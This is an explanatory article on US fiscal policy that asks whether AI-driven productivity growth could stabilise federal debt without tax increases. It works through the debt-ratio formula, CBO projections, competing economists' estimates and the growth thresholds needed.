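# Whether AI-driven growth could fund public budgets without higher taxes

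## How economic growth changes a government's budget

Governments get most of their money by taxing what people and companies earn and spend. When the economy grows, there is more to tax, so revenue rises even if tax rates stay the same. If artificial intelligence (AI) lets economies grow much faster than they do today, governments might collect enough extra money to pay for pensions, health care and the interest on their debts without raising tax rates.

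Besides revenue, growth changes how much a government spends, the size of its existing debt relative to the economy, and the interest rate it pays to borrow. Some of these changes make the budget worse. The United States is the usual test case because economists have modelled its federal budget in the most detail.

### Deficits, debt and one formula

A government runs a deficit when it spends more in a year than it collects. In the fiscal year ending 30 September 2026, the US federal government spent $7.40 trillion and collected $5.40 trillion, according to the Treasury figures in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The primary deficit leaves out interest on the debt. A government that collects $100 billion, spends $103 billion on programmes and pays $4 billion in interest has a deficit of $7 billion and a primary deficit of $3 billion. Economists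 separate the two to see the effect of current taxes and programmes without the interest owed on past borrowing.

The debt ratio is government debt held by the public as a percentage of a year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in that year. News stories often give a total above $40 trillion for U.S. debt, but that includes money that one part of the government owes another, such as the reserves of Social Security, the federal pension scheme. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a Washington group that campaigns for smaller deficits, puts the debt held by the public at $32.3 trillion in *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026).

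One formula links these quantities from year to year:

*this year's debt ratio = last year's debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit*

In the formula, the primary deficit is a share of this year's GDP. The formula is an accounting identity. A government owes what it owed last year, plus interest, plus whatever it borrows to cover its primary deficit. Dividing that sum by this year's GDP, which is last year's GDP times one plus the growth rate, gives the formula.

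Suppose a country has GDP of $1,000 billion and debt of the same size, a debt ratio of 100%. It pays 4% interest, its economy grows by 5%, and its primary deficit is 2% of GDP. Interest adds $40 billion to the debt and the primary deficit adds $21 billion, bringing the debt to $1,061 billion, while GDP rises to $1,050 billion. The debt ratio therefore rises by only about one point, to 101%, although the government ran a deficit of nearly 6% of GDP. If the economy grows by 7% instead and everything else stays the same, the government still borrows about $61 billion, but the ratio falls to about 99% because GDP grows faster than the debt.

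Both rates in the formula are nominal, meaning they include inflation. Headlines usually report real growth, which excludes inflation. An economy with 2% real growth and 2% inflation has nominal growth of about 4%, which is the rate to compare with the interest rate on government bonds. If the two rates are equal, the debt ratio rises by the primary deficit. If growth is higher, a government can run a modest primary deficit indefinitely without the ratio rising. If the interest rate is higher, the ratio rises even when the primary deficit is zero.

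The formula gives nearly the same US federal debt ratio for 2026 as the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that projects the federal budget. The figures in CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) imply an interest rate of about 3.4% on a starting debt of 99.4% of GDP, nominal growth of about 5.1% and a primary deficit of 2.6% of GDP. With these figures, the formula gives a debt ratio of 100.4%. CBO projects 100.6%, and the small difference reflects borrowing that the deficit does not count, such as money for federal loans.

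### Four channels from growth to the debt ratio

An economy can grow by adding workers, adding machines, or making better use of both. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures how well an economy uses them, as output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a bakery with the same staff and ovens bakes 2% more bread because new software plans its shifts, its TFP has risen by 2%. Another oven would also raise output per baker, but it would not raise TFP, because the bakery would be using more capital. Economists commonly model AI as a rise in TFP.

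Faster growth affects the debt ratio in four ways. It raises revenue, and spending may or may not keep pace. It also shrinks old debt relative to GDP and raises interest rates. In the formula, changes in revenue and spending appear in the primary deficit, the shrinking of old debt in the growth rate, and borrowing costs in the interest rate.

Revenue is the tax base times the effective tax rate. The tax base is the income, spending or wealth to which a tax applies, and the effective rate is the share of income actually paid in tax after deductions, deferral and exemptions. An investor who gains $100 on shares, sells half of them and pays 20% tax on the $50 gain from the sale has paid $10, an effective rate of 10%. If every kind of income grows by 10% and effective rates stay the same, revenue also grows by 10%, so its share of GDP does not change. Growth by itself therefore improves the budget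 only if some other part of the budget grows more slowly.

Growth can change the share of national income that a government collects in two ways, even if tax law stays the same. The first is bracket creep. US income tax brackets are indexed, meaning they rise automatically with prices, so inflation alone does not push anyone into a higher bracket. But when pay rises faster than prices, more of it falls into the brackets with higher rates, and the government takes a larger share of income. The second is a shift between kinds of income that are taxed at different effective rates, such as income from work and income from assets. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work. If a country earns $100 and workers receive $60 of it in pay and benefits, its labour share is 60%. The other 40% is the capital share, which includes profits, interest, rents and other income from owning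 assets. CBO projects that individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which both fall heavily on wages, will bring in 82% of federal revenue in 2026, while corporate income tax will bring in 7%. If AI raises profits much more than pay, revenue may well grow more slowly than GDP.

How growth affects spending depends on rules and politics. A pension indexed to prices keeps its buying power but shrinks relative to a growing economy, whereas a pension indexed to wages keeps up. Discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year, including defence, has no such rule. The Congressional Budget Office mostly assumes that it rises with prices, so it falls relative to GDP, which grows faster (Swagel (2026), *The Budget and Economic Outlook*). More economic growth would make it fall faster in these projections, but Congress may choose to spend more if it has more revenue.

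Growth shrinks existing government debt relative to GDP. Most Treasury bonds promise a fixed number of dollars (a minority rise with inflation), so if GDP doubles, the debt from those bonds halves as a share of GDP. Governments that owe more benefit more. An extra percentage point of growth lowers a debt-to-GDP ratio of 100% by about one point in a year, but lowers a ratio of 50% by only about half a point.

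But faster growth also raises interest rates, which adds to the government's borrowing costs. CBO expects rates to stay above their average of the past decade, and *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) attributes this to larger federal debt and faster productivity growth. In standard economic theory, faster productivity growth raises the return on investment, so companies want to borrow more, while people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. Both push up interest rates. The government's interest costs rise slowly because each bond pays its original rate until it falls due, but the higher rates eventually apply to the whole debt.

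### The American starting point

CBO's baseline runs to 2036, and the agency extends it to 2056 in a separate set of long-term data. The 2056 column below draws on two publications that describe those data, Auerbach and Gale's *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* (2026) and CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

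| Percentage of GDP | 2026 | 2036 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.5 | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| Social Security | 5.2 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Major health care programmes | 6.0 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| All other programmes | 8.9 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| Net interest | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Total deficit | 5.8 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Primary deficit | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Debt held by the public | 101 | 120 | 175 |

The previous record for the US debt-to-GDP ratio was 106%, just after the Second World War. Other rich countries also have high debt. Counting all levels of government, Japan owes about twice its annual GDP or more, and Italy and France each owe more than their annual GDP.

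Ageing and health care are pushing American government spending up. More people are drawing Social Security and using Medicare, the federal health insurance for people over 65, while a smaller share of the population earns the wages that pay for them. CBO expects labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, to fall from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036. Medicare spending alone rises from 3.3% of GDP to 4.2% over the coming decade. If spending on Social Security and health care stayed at its 2026 share of GDP, the 2056 budget would show a small primary surplus, all else equal.

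Yet the primary deficit hardly changes over the thirty years, because other programmes shrink relative to GDP and revenue rises. The total deficit widens because of interest. Auerbach and Gale note that in CBO's projections the average interest rate on federal debt passes the nominal growth rate in 2031 and is 0.63 percentage points above it by 2056. With debt at 172% of GDP, CBO's figure for 2055, that gap adds about one percentage point to the debt ratio in a year, and the primary deficit adds another two. Even when Auerbach and Gale held the average rate at its 2027 level, debt reached 152% of GDP in 2056.

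They also calculated that to keep the ratio at 99% in 2056, Congress would need spending cuts or tax increases worth 2.33% of GDP every year, starting in 2027. If all of that came from income tax, income tax revenue would have to rise by 27%. To make those measures unnecessary, faster growth would have to improve the budget by roughly the same amount.

The budget outlook has mostly worsened since February. The 2026 deficit was $1.99 trillion (6.2% of GDP, according to CRFB), compared with CBO's projection of $1.85 trillion, partly because the government had to refund tariffs. CRFB estimates that the government owed about $200 billion more than CBO had projected, but GDP was also larger, so debt ended the year at 100% of GDP, no higher than forecast. This is a small example of how a larger GDP reduces the burden of existing debt. Borrowing costs are more worrying. On 8 October the ten-year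 Treasury yield was more than a percentage point above CBO's projection, according to CRFB's *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026). CBO calculated the same day that debt would reach 124% of GDP in 2036 if rates averaged half a percentage point above its forecast, and 133% if they averaged one and a half points above it.

### What current law already assumes about taxes

A baseline is a projection of what the budget would be if tax and spending laws "generally remained unchanged" (CBO 2026), a wording that allows for some exceptions. Analysts measure other scenarios, including faster growth from AI, against this baseline, which already includes a little AI-driven growth. So a claim that growth makes higher taxes unnecessary depends on which taxes the baseline contains.

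CBO's budget projections include some tax increases that people are not yet paying. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of 2025, included several temporary tax cuts, such as one for workers who receive tips. CBO has to assume that these cuts end on schedule. CRFB's *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) lists their expiry and bracket creep among the reasons income tax revenue rises. By 2056, the two together add 1.4% of GDP a year to individual income tax revenue, compared with 2025, without new legislation.

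The baseline also includes revenue from tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down on 20 February 2026, nine days after CBO published its projections. Auerbach and Gale estimate that losing half of the projected tariff revenue would add 16 percentage points to the debt ratio in 2056. CBO also assumes that the government will keep paying Social Security retirement benefits in full after the retirement fund runs out of reserves in 2032. The law would instead cut benefits by an average of 28%, as CRFB explains.

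Auerbach and Gale therefore built a second projection, called "current policy", in which Congress makes the temporary tax cuts permanent and spends enough to maintain government services. Debt then reaches 211% of GDP in 2056 instead of 175%.

"No higher taxes" can mean that Congress passes no new tax increase. The starting point is then the 175% path, and households still lose their temporary tax cuts. It can also mean that households keep paying today's rates, which is probably how most voters would understand it. The starting point is then between 175% and 211%, because only about a third of the difference between the two primary deficits in 2056 comes from taxes, with the rest from spending. Even under current policy, revenue rises to 18.4% of GDP, mostly because of bracket creep. To prevent that too, Congress would have to index the brackets to incomes, which would leave a larger gap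 for growth to fill.

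## The argument that AI growth makes higher taxes unnecessary

The case for relying on growth combines a forecast about AI with several assumptions about the budget. In full, it has five premises:

1. AI raises economic growth by enough, and soon enough.
2. Revenue rises at least in step with GDP while tax rates stay the same.
3. Spending on programmes rises more slowly than GDP.
4. Higher interest costs do not absorb the gain.
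5. Governments keep the gain instead of spending it or handing it back in tax cuts.

Popular versions of the argument leave out some of these factors. As The Daily Economy's *AI Won't Fix America's Looming Debt Crisis* summarizes it, an AI boom brings in much more revenue and holds interest rates down until the deficit becomes a surplus. That version covers growth, revenue and interest but omits spending, which matters more than revenue in the most detailed estimate.

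### What happens if a premise fails

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes that AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector, beyond what the Congressional Budget Office already projects, and that all incomes rise in proportion. After thirty years, GDP is 16% larger than it would otherwise be, and debt is 136% of GDP instead of 175%. Of that 39-point improvement, 30 points come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP and only 2 from revenue. The other 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to GDP, net of the higher interest on it.

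CBO's baseline already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the coming decade. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, points out that AI might deliver only the productivity growth that CBO already expects, which would leave the deficit as projected. Even if AI raises growth further, the gains could come late, and the government would keep borrowing while it waited. Electric motors were on the market by 1890, but productivity in American factories did not surge until the 1920s. AI could spread faster because companies already have the computers and networks it needs.

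AI could raise GDP but lower revenue as a share of GDP if it moves income from wages to more lightly taxed capital. For example, if GDP in 2056 were 16% larger than CBO projects but revenue were only 10% larger, revenue would be 17.8% of GDP instead of the projected 18.8%.

If spending keeps pace with GDP, the 30 points that Dynan and colleagues attribute to spending would disappear. Debt would reach roughly 166% of GDP in 2056, so even a 16% larger economy would barely change the outlook.

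Higher interest costs offset part of the gain. Dynan and colleagues assume, as CBO does, that interest rates rise by about as much as TFP growth does. If rates did not rise, the debt ratio would be another 12 points lower, so higher rates eliminate about a quarter of the possible improvement. *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), a column in the Washington Examiner, describes a model in which faster growth makes the deficit larger. When productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 2.7% a year, the deficit in 2035 is 7.9% of GDP instead of 7.2%, because interest and health care costs rise by more than revenue. The model assumes that productivity in health care does not improve, the assumption that AI optimists would dispute first.

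The last premise is that Congress will neither spend the extra money nor use it to cut taxes. If it does either, households may well be better off, but most of the improvement in the debt ratio is lost. The Daily Economy considers this the likely outcome, because voters reward politicians for benefits now and rarely for paying down debt. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also expect strong demand for tax cuts after a windfall but almost none for tax increases if growth disappoints.

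### Three claims about what growth can do

The most modest claim is that growth would slow the rise in debt relative to GDP, so Congress could act later or phase in changes. In *The silent wager*, a study for the German state development bank KfW, Bales (2026) simulated the US debt ratio with and without AI. The ratio rises from 101% in 2026 to 185% in 2056 without any AI gains, and to 139% if AI adds 0.4 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Without AI, debt would pass 139% in the early 2040s, so the extra growth postpones that level by roughly fifteen years. The ratio still rises with AI, even though Bales held market interest rates constant at 4.3%.

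A stronger claim is that growth would stabilise the debt ratio, so that the government would still run deficits but its debt would grow no faster than the economy. Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.5 points of productivity growth would stabilise the ratio near 124% by 2055, compared with 172% in CBO's projection. Their figure is lower than the 136% that Dynan and colleagues found for 2056, at least partly because Kung and colleagues assume that spending on Medicare, Medicaid and discretionary programmes does not respond to growth. A stable ratio could still be risky, because with debt at 124% of GDP, each additional percentage point on the average interest rate would cost 1.24% of GDP a year, about a quarter more than at today's level of debt.

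The strongest claim is that growth removes any need for higher taxes. This holds only if the debt ratio stays stable as the population ages and voters accept the level of spending that keeps it stable. A government could stabilise the ratio by letting pensions and public services fall far behind wages, but it would need more money if voters then demanded improvements.

Bracket creep also makes it unclear what counts as a higher tax. If a country taxes income at 10% up to $50,000 and at 20% above that, with the threshold indexed to prices, a worker who earns $60,000 pays $7,000, or 11.7% of income. If the worker's pay rises by 16% after inflation, to $69,600 in today's money, the tax bill rises to $8,920, or 12.8% of income.

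So growth could make higher tax *rates* unnecessary partly by raising the *share* of income that people pay in tax. Some voters would accept this because their take-home pay would still rise, as it does by $7,680 for the worker in the example. Others would call it a tax increase that nobody voted for. Dynan and colleagues leave open whether people would see the higher share as a continuation of current tax policy. Federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP over the past six decades, which suggests that Congress does not let the share drift upwards for long.

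### Who claims what

Joe Davis, chief economist of the fund manager Vanguard, wrote in a column that an AI boom could give Congress time to reform the budget early and gradually (summarised in Vanguard, 2025). If AI disappoints, he warned, "the era of tough choices will arrive sooner" than markets expect. Investment Officer reports that Vanguard sees a 50% chance that AI lifts US growth to 3% or more and a 35% chance that deficits dominate the economy instead.

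This version is the easiest to defend because it needs only some extra growth, part of which the government keeps. Extra time is also useful, because people can plan for a pension change that begins in fifteen years but not for one that begins next year. The danger is that Congress does nothing with it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made a bolder claim about growth, though not specifically about AI. When total US debt passed $40 trillion in August 2026, he told CNBC that "we can grow our way out of that", according to Lichtenberg's *Scott Bessent on the national debt* (2026). He argued that letting companies immediately deduct the full cost of new factories and equipment reduces revenue now but enlarges the tax base later. At the G20 finance ministers' meeting at the end of the month, he said that "the only way" out was "to grow our way out of it", and recommended deregulation and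 support for the private sector, according to Axios' *Scott Bessent's message to the G20*.

Rebecca Patterson, host of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?*, took Bessent to mean growth "presumably through A.I." and to be speaking mainly about the debt ratio. It is sensible to read him as speaking about the ratio, since growth alone cannot repay $40 trillion. The formula for the ratio then supports his position, provided that growth is fast enough. Besides growth, Bessent promised in the CNBC interview a package of spending cuts and revenue measures, and savings of several hundred billion dollars from a crackdown on fraud.

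The administration's projections assume real growth of 3% a year. CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* reports that CBO expects about 1.8% in the longer run. Over ten years, the difference would make GDP about 12% larger, more than twice the gain that Dynan and colleagues assume for the first decade. The Washington Examiner column infers that AI plays a significant part in the 3% figure. That figure isn't absurd, since the column cites research in which AI raises productivity growth to 2.7% a year, and even modest growth in the number of workers would bring GDP growth close to 3%.

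The administration projects that the deficit will halve over ten years, but it also assumes lower interest rates and higher tariffs. Tariffs are taxes on imports, so the projection relies on higher taxes as well as growth.

Elon Musk goes furthest, saying on a 2025 podcast that large-scale use of AI and robotics is "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S ..." (quoted in Pringle, 2026). He did not mention tax rates, but if AI solved the crisis, Congress would presumably not need to raise them to control the debt.

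*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) offers the best support for Musk's view, although it ultimately rejects it. The paper simulated a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity. When this rise worked like an ordinary productivity boom, the annual deficit fell by more than $2 trillion, almost 5% of GDP, and the primary deficit became a surplus. The effects it treats as specific to AI, such as job losses and longer lives, then cancelled between half and two-thirds of the improvement.

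AI might also reduce government spending directly, which most earlier sources of growth did not do. Technology leaders promise cheaper public services and slower growth in Medicare and Medicaid spending, according to Reason's *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*. Health care is a plausible source of savings because it is expensive and inefficient. If AI kept spending on the major federal health programmes at its 2026 share of GDP, the government would save 2.1% of GDP in 2056. The savings from running the rest of the government more cheaply would be smaller. Discretionary spending was 6.1% of GDP in 2025, so making all of it 10% cheaper would save about 0.6% of GDP.

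Together these savings would exceed the 2.33% of GDP that Auerbach and Gale say is needed to keep the debt ratio near its present level. But that figure is for savings that start in full in 2027, while the health savings would take decades to build up. The savings also help the budget only if the government pays less. If AI halves a hospital's cost of reading scans but Medicare pays the same fee, the hospital keeps the difference.

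### How much higher tax brackets add

Bracket creep is central to Bales's optimism about revenue. He assumes a revenue elasticity of 1.53, meaning that each 1% increase in GDP raises US government revenue by 1.53%. Because this elasticity is above 1, the government would collect a growing share of national income as GDP grows.

CBO's modelling points to a much smaller effect. Its report *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* (2025), the source of Dynan and colleagues' revenue estimate, projects that an extra 0.5 percentage points of TFP growth a year would raise revenue as a share of GDP by 0.14 points after thirty years. With GDP 16% larger, that implies an elasticity of revenue to GDP of about 1.05. At Bales's elasticity of 1.53, the share would rise by about 1.5 points, more than ten times as much.

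The two figures probably differ because one measures revenue against productivity and the other against GDP. Bales took 1.53 from the work of Kung and colleagues, whose article also gives an elasticity of 1.07 and calls bracket creep "a relatively small effect". They derived their elasticities from CBO's rules of thumb for how the economy affects the budget. In the CBO (2024) edition of those rules, a productivity shortfall that builds to roughly 1% over ten years lowers GDP by 1.4%. GDP falls further because companies also invest less. If revenue falls by 1.07% for each 1% of lost GDP, it falls by about 1.5% for each 1% of lost productivity, which is close to Bales's 1.53.

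Bales applies the higher number to GDP. He also adds the productivity gain directly to GDP growth, leaving out the extra investment that CBO expects to follow. In his simulation, a 1% productivity gain raises GDP by 1% and revenue by 1.53%, so revenue rises quickly as a share of GDP. In CBO's figures, the same gain raises GDP by 1.4% and revenue by about 1.5%, so revenue as a share of GDP hardly changes.

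The effect should be small for several reasons. Payroll taxes take a fixed percentage of wages up to a ceiling, so they do not grow faster than pay. People already far into the top bracket cannot move into a higher one. The 0.14% also excludes the bracket creep already in CBO's baseline. CBO's rules of thumb are less useful for estimating the effects of a much larger boom, because the agency considers them reliable only for changes in productivity growth of up to half a percentage point.

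Correcting the elasticity does not overturn Bales's overall result. He estimates that the debt ratio would fall by 46 percentage points with GDP about 12% larger, and Dynan and colleagues would get a fall of 51 points with GDP 16% larger if they also held interest rates constant. But the improvement in their estimate comes mostly from spending. The case for growth therefore depends less on the tax system than Bales suggests, and more on whether spending on pensions, health care and public services can grow more slowly than the rest of the economy.

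Who receives the extra income matters more for revenue than bracket creep does. In a second scenario, Dynan and colleagues assumed that all of it goes to the richest fifth of households, who paid 25.9% of their income in federal taxes in 2022, compared with 20.6% for all households. Taxing the gain at the higher rate raises about 0.7% of GDP more after thirty years, five times the effect of bracket creep. Debt falls by 49 points, compared with 39 in the first scenario, even though fewer people than in that scenario earn too much to qualify for Medicaid. The second scenario keeps the split between wages and capital income unchanged, and a shift towards capital could reverse the result.

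Even if Congress ended bracket creep by indexing the thresholds to wages, revenue would still grow roughly in step with GDP, which is all the second premise requires.

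## How much extra growth would be enough

Even if revenue keeps pace with GDP, an AI boom must be large enough and early enough to stop the debt ratio from rising. The growth rate required depends mainly on the deficit, which the simplest calculation treats as a fixed share of GDP.

### The threshold with a fixed deficit

The debt ratio holds steady when debt and GDP grow at the same rate. Suppose a country's debt and its GDP were both $1,000 billion last year, and it runs a deficit of 6% of GDP. If GDP grows to $1,064 billion, the deficit is $64 billion, so the debt also reaches $1,064 billion and the ratio stays at 100%. If GDP grows more slowly, the ratio rises. In general:

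*growth needed = deficit / (debt ratio − deficit)*

For the United States, with debt near 100% of GDP and a deficit of about 6%, this gives required nominal growth of 0.06 / 0.94, or 6.4%. With 2% inflation, that means real growth of about 4.3%. In its January forecast, CBO (2026) projected nominal growth of 4.1% in 2027 and 3.9% in 2028, with real growth of 1.8% in both years. Real growth would have to more than double. If the deficit were 7% of GDP, the country would need nominal growth of 7.5%.

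Natasha Sarin, a Yale law professor and co-founder of the Budget Lab, which models federal policy, gave a similar answer in September 2026. She told the CFR podcast that bending the debt curve would take annual growth "in the fours". Her host, Rebecca Patterson, had reached 4% by adding a real interest rate of 1.4% to a primary deficit of 2.6% of GDP. This sum gives the required real growth rate when debt equals GDP. It is slightly below 4.3% because Patterson's inputs imply a total deficit just under 6% of GDP.

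The economist Justin Wolfers used the same shortcut in November and got a much higher number. In *Can America Grow Its Way Out of Debt?* (2026), he added interest of 3% of GDP to a primary deficit of 3% and concluded that the economy must grow by 6% a year. A companion episode, *Could the AI Boom Solve America's Debt Problem?* (2026), specifies that this is "after inflation". But the government's interest bill is nominal, and part of it only compensates lenders for inflation. With Patterson's real rate of 1.4%, Wolfers's method gives 4.4%.

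Wolfers's 6% could still be right. In October the ten-year Treasury yield was above 5%, about three points more than the Federal Reserve's inflation target. If yields stay there until the government has refinanced all its debt, the real interest rate will be about 3%, as he assumes.

### How growth lowers the threshold and ageing raises it

A fixed deficit is a pessimistic assumption, because growth shrinks the deficit when spending lags behind GDP. The Fiscal Lab on Capitol Hill, a research group, allowed for this in September 2025. It calculated that real growth of 4.31% a year would eliminate the deficit by 2035, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, a budget think tank. That is almost the same growth rate as in the fixed-deficit calculation, but for a much harder goal. The estimate excludes the 2025 tax law, so the required rate would now be higher.

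The table below applies the same idea to the easier goal of keeping debt at 101% of GDP in 2036. It assumes CBO's February projections plus extra growth every year from 2027, with revenue staying at its projected share of GDP. The figures are approximate annual real growth rates, compared with CBO's projected 1.8%.

| If GDP is 1% larger, spending other than interest rises by | Interest rates as CBO projected | Interest rates one point higher |
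|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 3.7% | 4.5% |

CBO's own method comes close to the top row in the first decade. Dynan and colleagues explain that the agency's growth scenarios hold Medicare spending unchanged for ten years and discretionary spending unchanged throughout. That is unlikely in practice, since hospitals and government agencies have to compete for staff with employers whose pay is rising. The column with higher interest rates is more realistic, because market rates were already a percentage point above CBO's forecast in October and faster growth would tend to push them up further. A reasonable central estimate of the growth needed is therefore about 3.6%, twice what CBO expects.

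Ageing raises the threshold. By 2036, Social Security and the major health programmes will cost 1.4% of GDP more than in 2026. If nothing else changed, the deficit would increase from 6% to 7.4% of GDP, and the fixed-deficit threshold would rise from 6.4% to 8% in nominal terms.

CBO's projections, and so the table, already include these costs, but they also include an offsetting fall in discretionary spending, from 5.9% of GDP in 2026 to 4.8% in 2036 (House Budget Committee, 2026). If Congress kept discretionary spending at 5.9%, the growth needed in the middle row would rise from 3.1% to about 3.4%, even if interest rates matched CBO's projections.

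The economy has grown this fast before, averaging 3.5% a year from 1947 to 2000. The Center for American Entrepreneurship cites this record in *Faster growth is the key to tackling America's debt crisis* (2026) to argue for a return to that rate. But the workforce grew quickly in those decades, as the baby boomers reached working age and more women took jobs. Today it is barely growing, so almost all of the extra growth would have to come from productivity.

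### What forecasters expect

CBO's baseline attributes 0.1 percentage points of annual growth to AI, which makes output only 1% larger in 2036, according to Axios' *Deficits to stay high, fiscal trajectory "not sustainable"*. If growth were 3.6% a year instead of 1.8%, output would be about 19% larger.

CBO's method partly explains the small figure. The agency bases its long-run forecast on a weighted average of the past 25 years of TFP growth, then adds the effects of anything that differs greatly from that period (Betz 2025, *CBO's Economic Forecast*). For AI, it considered applications "currently in production", which companies take years to build into their work, according to Quartz. It finished the forecast on 3 December 2025, so the estimate excludes the more capable tools that followed. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director and one of Dynan's co-authors, said he would now assume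 "a bigger boost from artificial intelligence" but that nobody can know the real number, Columbia Gorge News reports.

CBO's slides show a two-thirds chance that nominal growth will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. The fixed-deficit threshold of 6.4% is well above that range. Real growth of 3.1%, or about 5.1% in nominal terms, is at the top of it.

In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, published a year-by-year projection of AI's effect on TFP. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, used CBO's rules of thumb to convert it into budget figures. Its memo, *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026), estimates that AI would make GDP about 1.9% larger and federal debt about $435 billion smaller by 2035. By comparison, CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might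 Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) projects deficits totalling $24.4 trillion from 2027 to 2036. Together, the smaller debt and larger GDP would lower the ratio of debt to GDP by about three percentage points. The memo gives inconsistent figures for the reduction in the annual deficit, 0.3% of GDP in the main text and 0.1% in an endnote, but both are small compared with a deficit of about 6% of GDP.

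Survey forecasts are higher. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists and AI experts and published their forecasts in March 2026. According to the Center for American Progress' *Why the National Debt Matters More Than It Used To*, productivity grows by about 2.5% a year in the survey's middle scenario, compared with a little under 2% over the past decade. Sarin calls 2.5% the moderate case and notes that productivity grew at a similar rate in the decade after the internet took off.

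Productivity growth of 2.5% would bring GDP growth to just under 3%, because hours worked are rising slowly. That is enough only under the more favourable assumptions in the table. This fits the Budget Lab's finding that 2.5% productivity growth would steady the debt at around 105% of GDP, leaving out the cost of job losses. Sarin's figure, "in the fours", is higher, probably because it holds the deficit fixed.

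This 2.5% is a rate of productivity growth, not GDP growth. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation cites a 2026 survey of economists, AI professionals and policy researchers in which the median forecast for GDP growth was also close to 2.5%. If GDP rather than productivity grows at that rate, debt still rises, reaching between 106% and 109% of GDP in 2036 under the assumptions in the top two rows of the table and CBO's interest rates.

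Most economists expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, according to a review by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems (cited by the Center for American Progress). Only the upper part of that range comes near the 1.8 extra points in the central estimate. People in the AI industry mostly expect far more growth than economists do, because they are more confident about what AI will be able to do.

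The extra growth also has to last. If AI lets an insurance company's staff process 50% more claims after five years, their productivity grows by more than 8% a year and then levels off, unless the AI keeps improving or the company finds new uses for it. The Center for American Progress considers this the biggest problem with relying on AI, because the debt ratio would start rising again after a one-off gain.

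Forecasts for other rich countries are similarly modest. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects its members' debt to rise from 110% of output to roughly 150% by 2036. In Reuters' *Analysis-AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies* (March 2026), the OECD's Filiz Unsal said an AI productivity surge would lower the 2036 figure by 10 percentage points if it also increased employment. That would offset only a quarter of the projected rise. Employment matters because people in work pay more tax and usually need less support. OECD research also suggests that AI could raise productivity in Italy and Japan, which both have very high debt, by only half as much as in the United States.

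In the same article, Kevin Khang of Vanguard estimated that US growth of 3% a year until 2040 would slow the rise in debt, leaving it at around 120% of GDP by the late 2030s. CBO projects that level for 2036 with growth of only 1.8%. Khang's estimate requires faster growth to reach the same level because he starts from a gloomier outlook, in which debt reaches 180% of GDP if AI disappoints, growth slows and investors demand higher interest rates.

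All of these growth forecasts predate the faster AI progress of autumn 2026. The Penn Wharton and CBO estimates date from 2025, and Third Way's memo of June 2026 uses Penn Wharton's assumptions. The OECD estimate and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey date from the spring. Forecasters would probably give higher numbers today, although more capable AI does not raise productivity until companies use it. Wolfers was still sceptical at the end of November, when he offered in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (2026) to bet a million dollars, at even odds, that US growth will not average 6% over the next decade. He would probably win that bet, but growth of 3.6% could be enough to stabilise the debt.

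### Why Kent Smetters expects little effect

Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, expects AI to have only a tiny effect on US debt within a decade. He says faster growth would do little to change that, mainly because spending would rise too. Social Security calculates a new retiree's first pension from wages across the economy, so higher productivity raises that pension. Even if AI's effect on productivity doubled, "it barely moves the balance because the initial benefits go up", he said in Pringle (2026), *Trump plans to grow his way out of $40 trillion debt crisis*. Health care spending faces similar pressure, because doctors will prefer patients who pay privately if pay rises elsewhere and Medicare's fees do not.

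He also doubts that the current growth will last, because he expects the AI investment boom to end after three to five years. Faster growth also raises interest rates. In an April article on the administration's growth forecast, Fortune (2026) reported that about $750 billion in extra interest would cancel half of a $1.5 trillion improvement in the deficit.

Smetters's point about pensions is weakest in the first decade. Only new retirees receive the higher starting pension, while existing retirees' pensions rise with prices. Many recipients in 2036 will have retired before the boom or early in it, so Social Security spending would lag well behind GDP. His point about health care is stronger, because CBO assumes that Medicare spending does not respond to faster growth at all for ten years. If he is right that nearly all spending keeps pace with growth, the bottom row of the table applies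 and the economy needs to grow by 3.7% to 4.5% a year.

### What the productivity data show

American productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in six years, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

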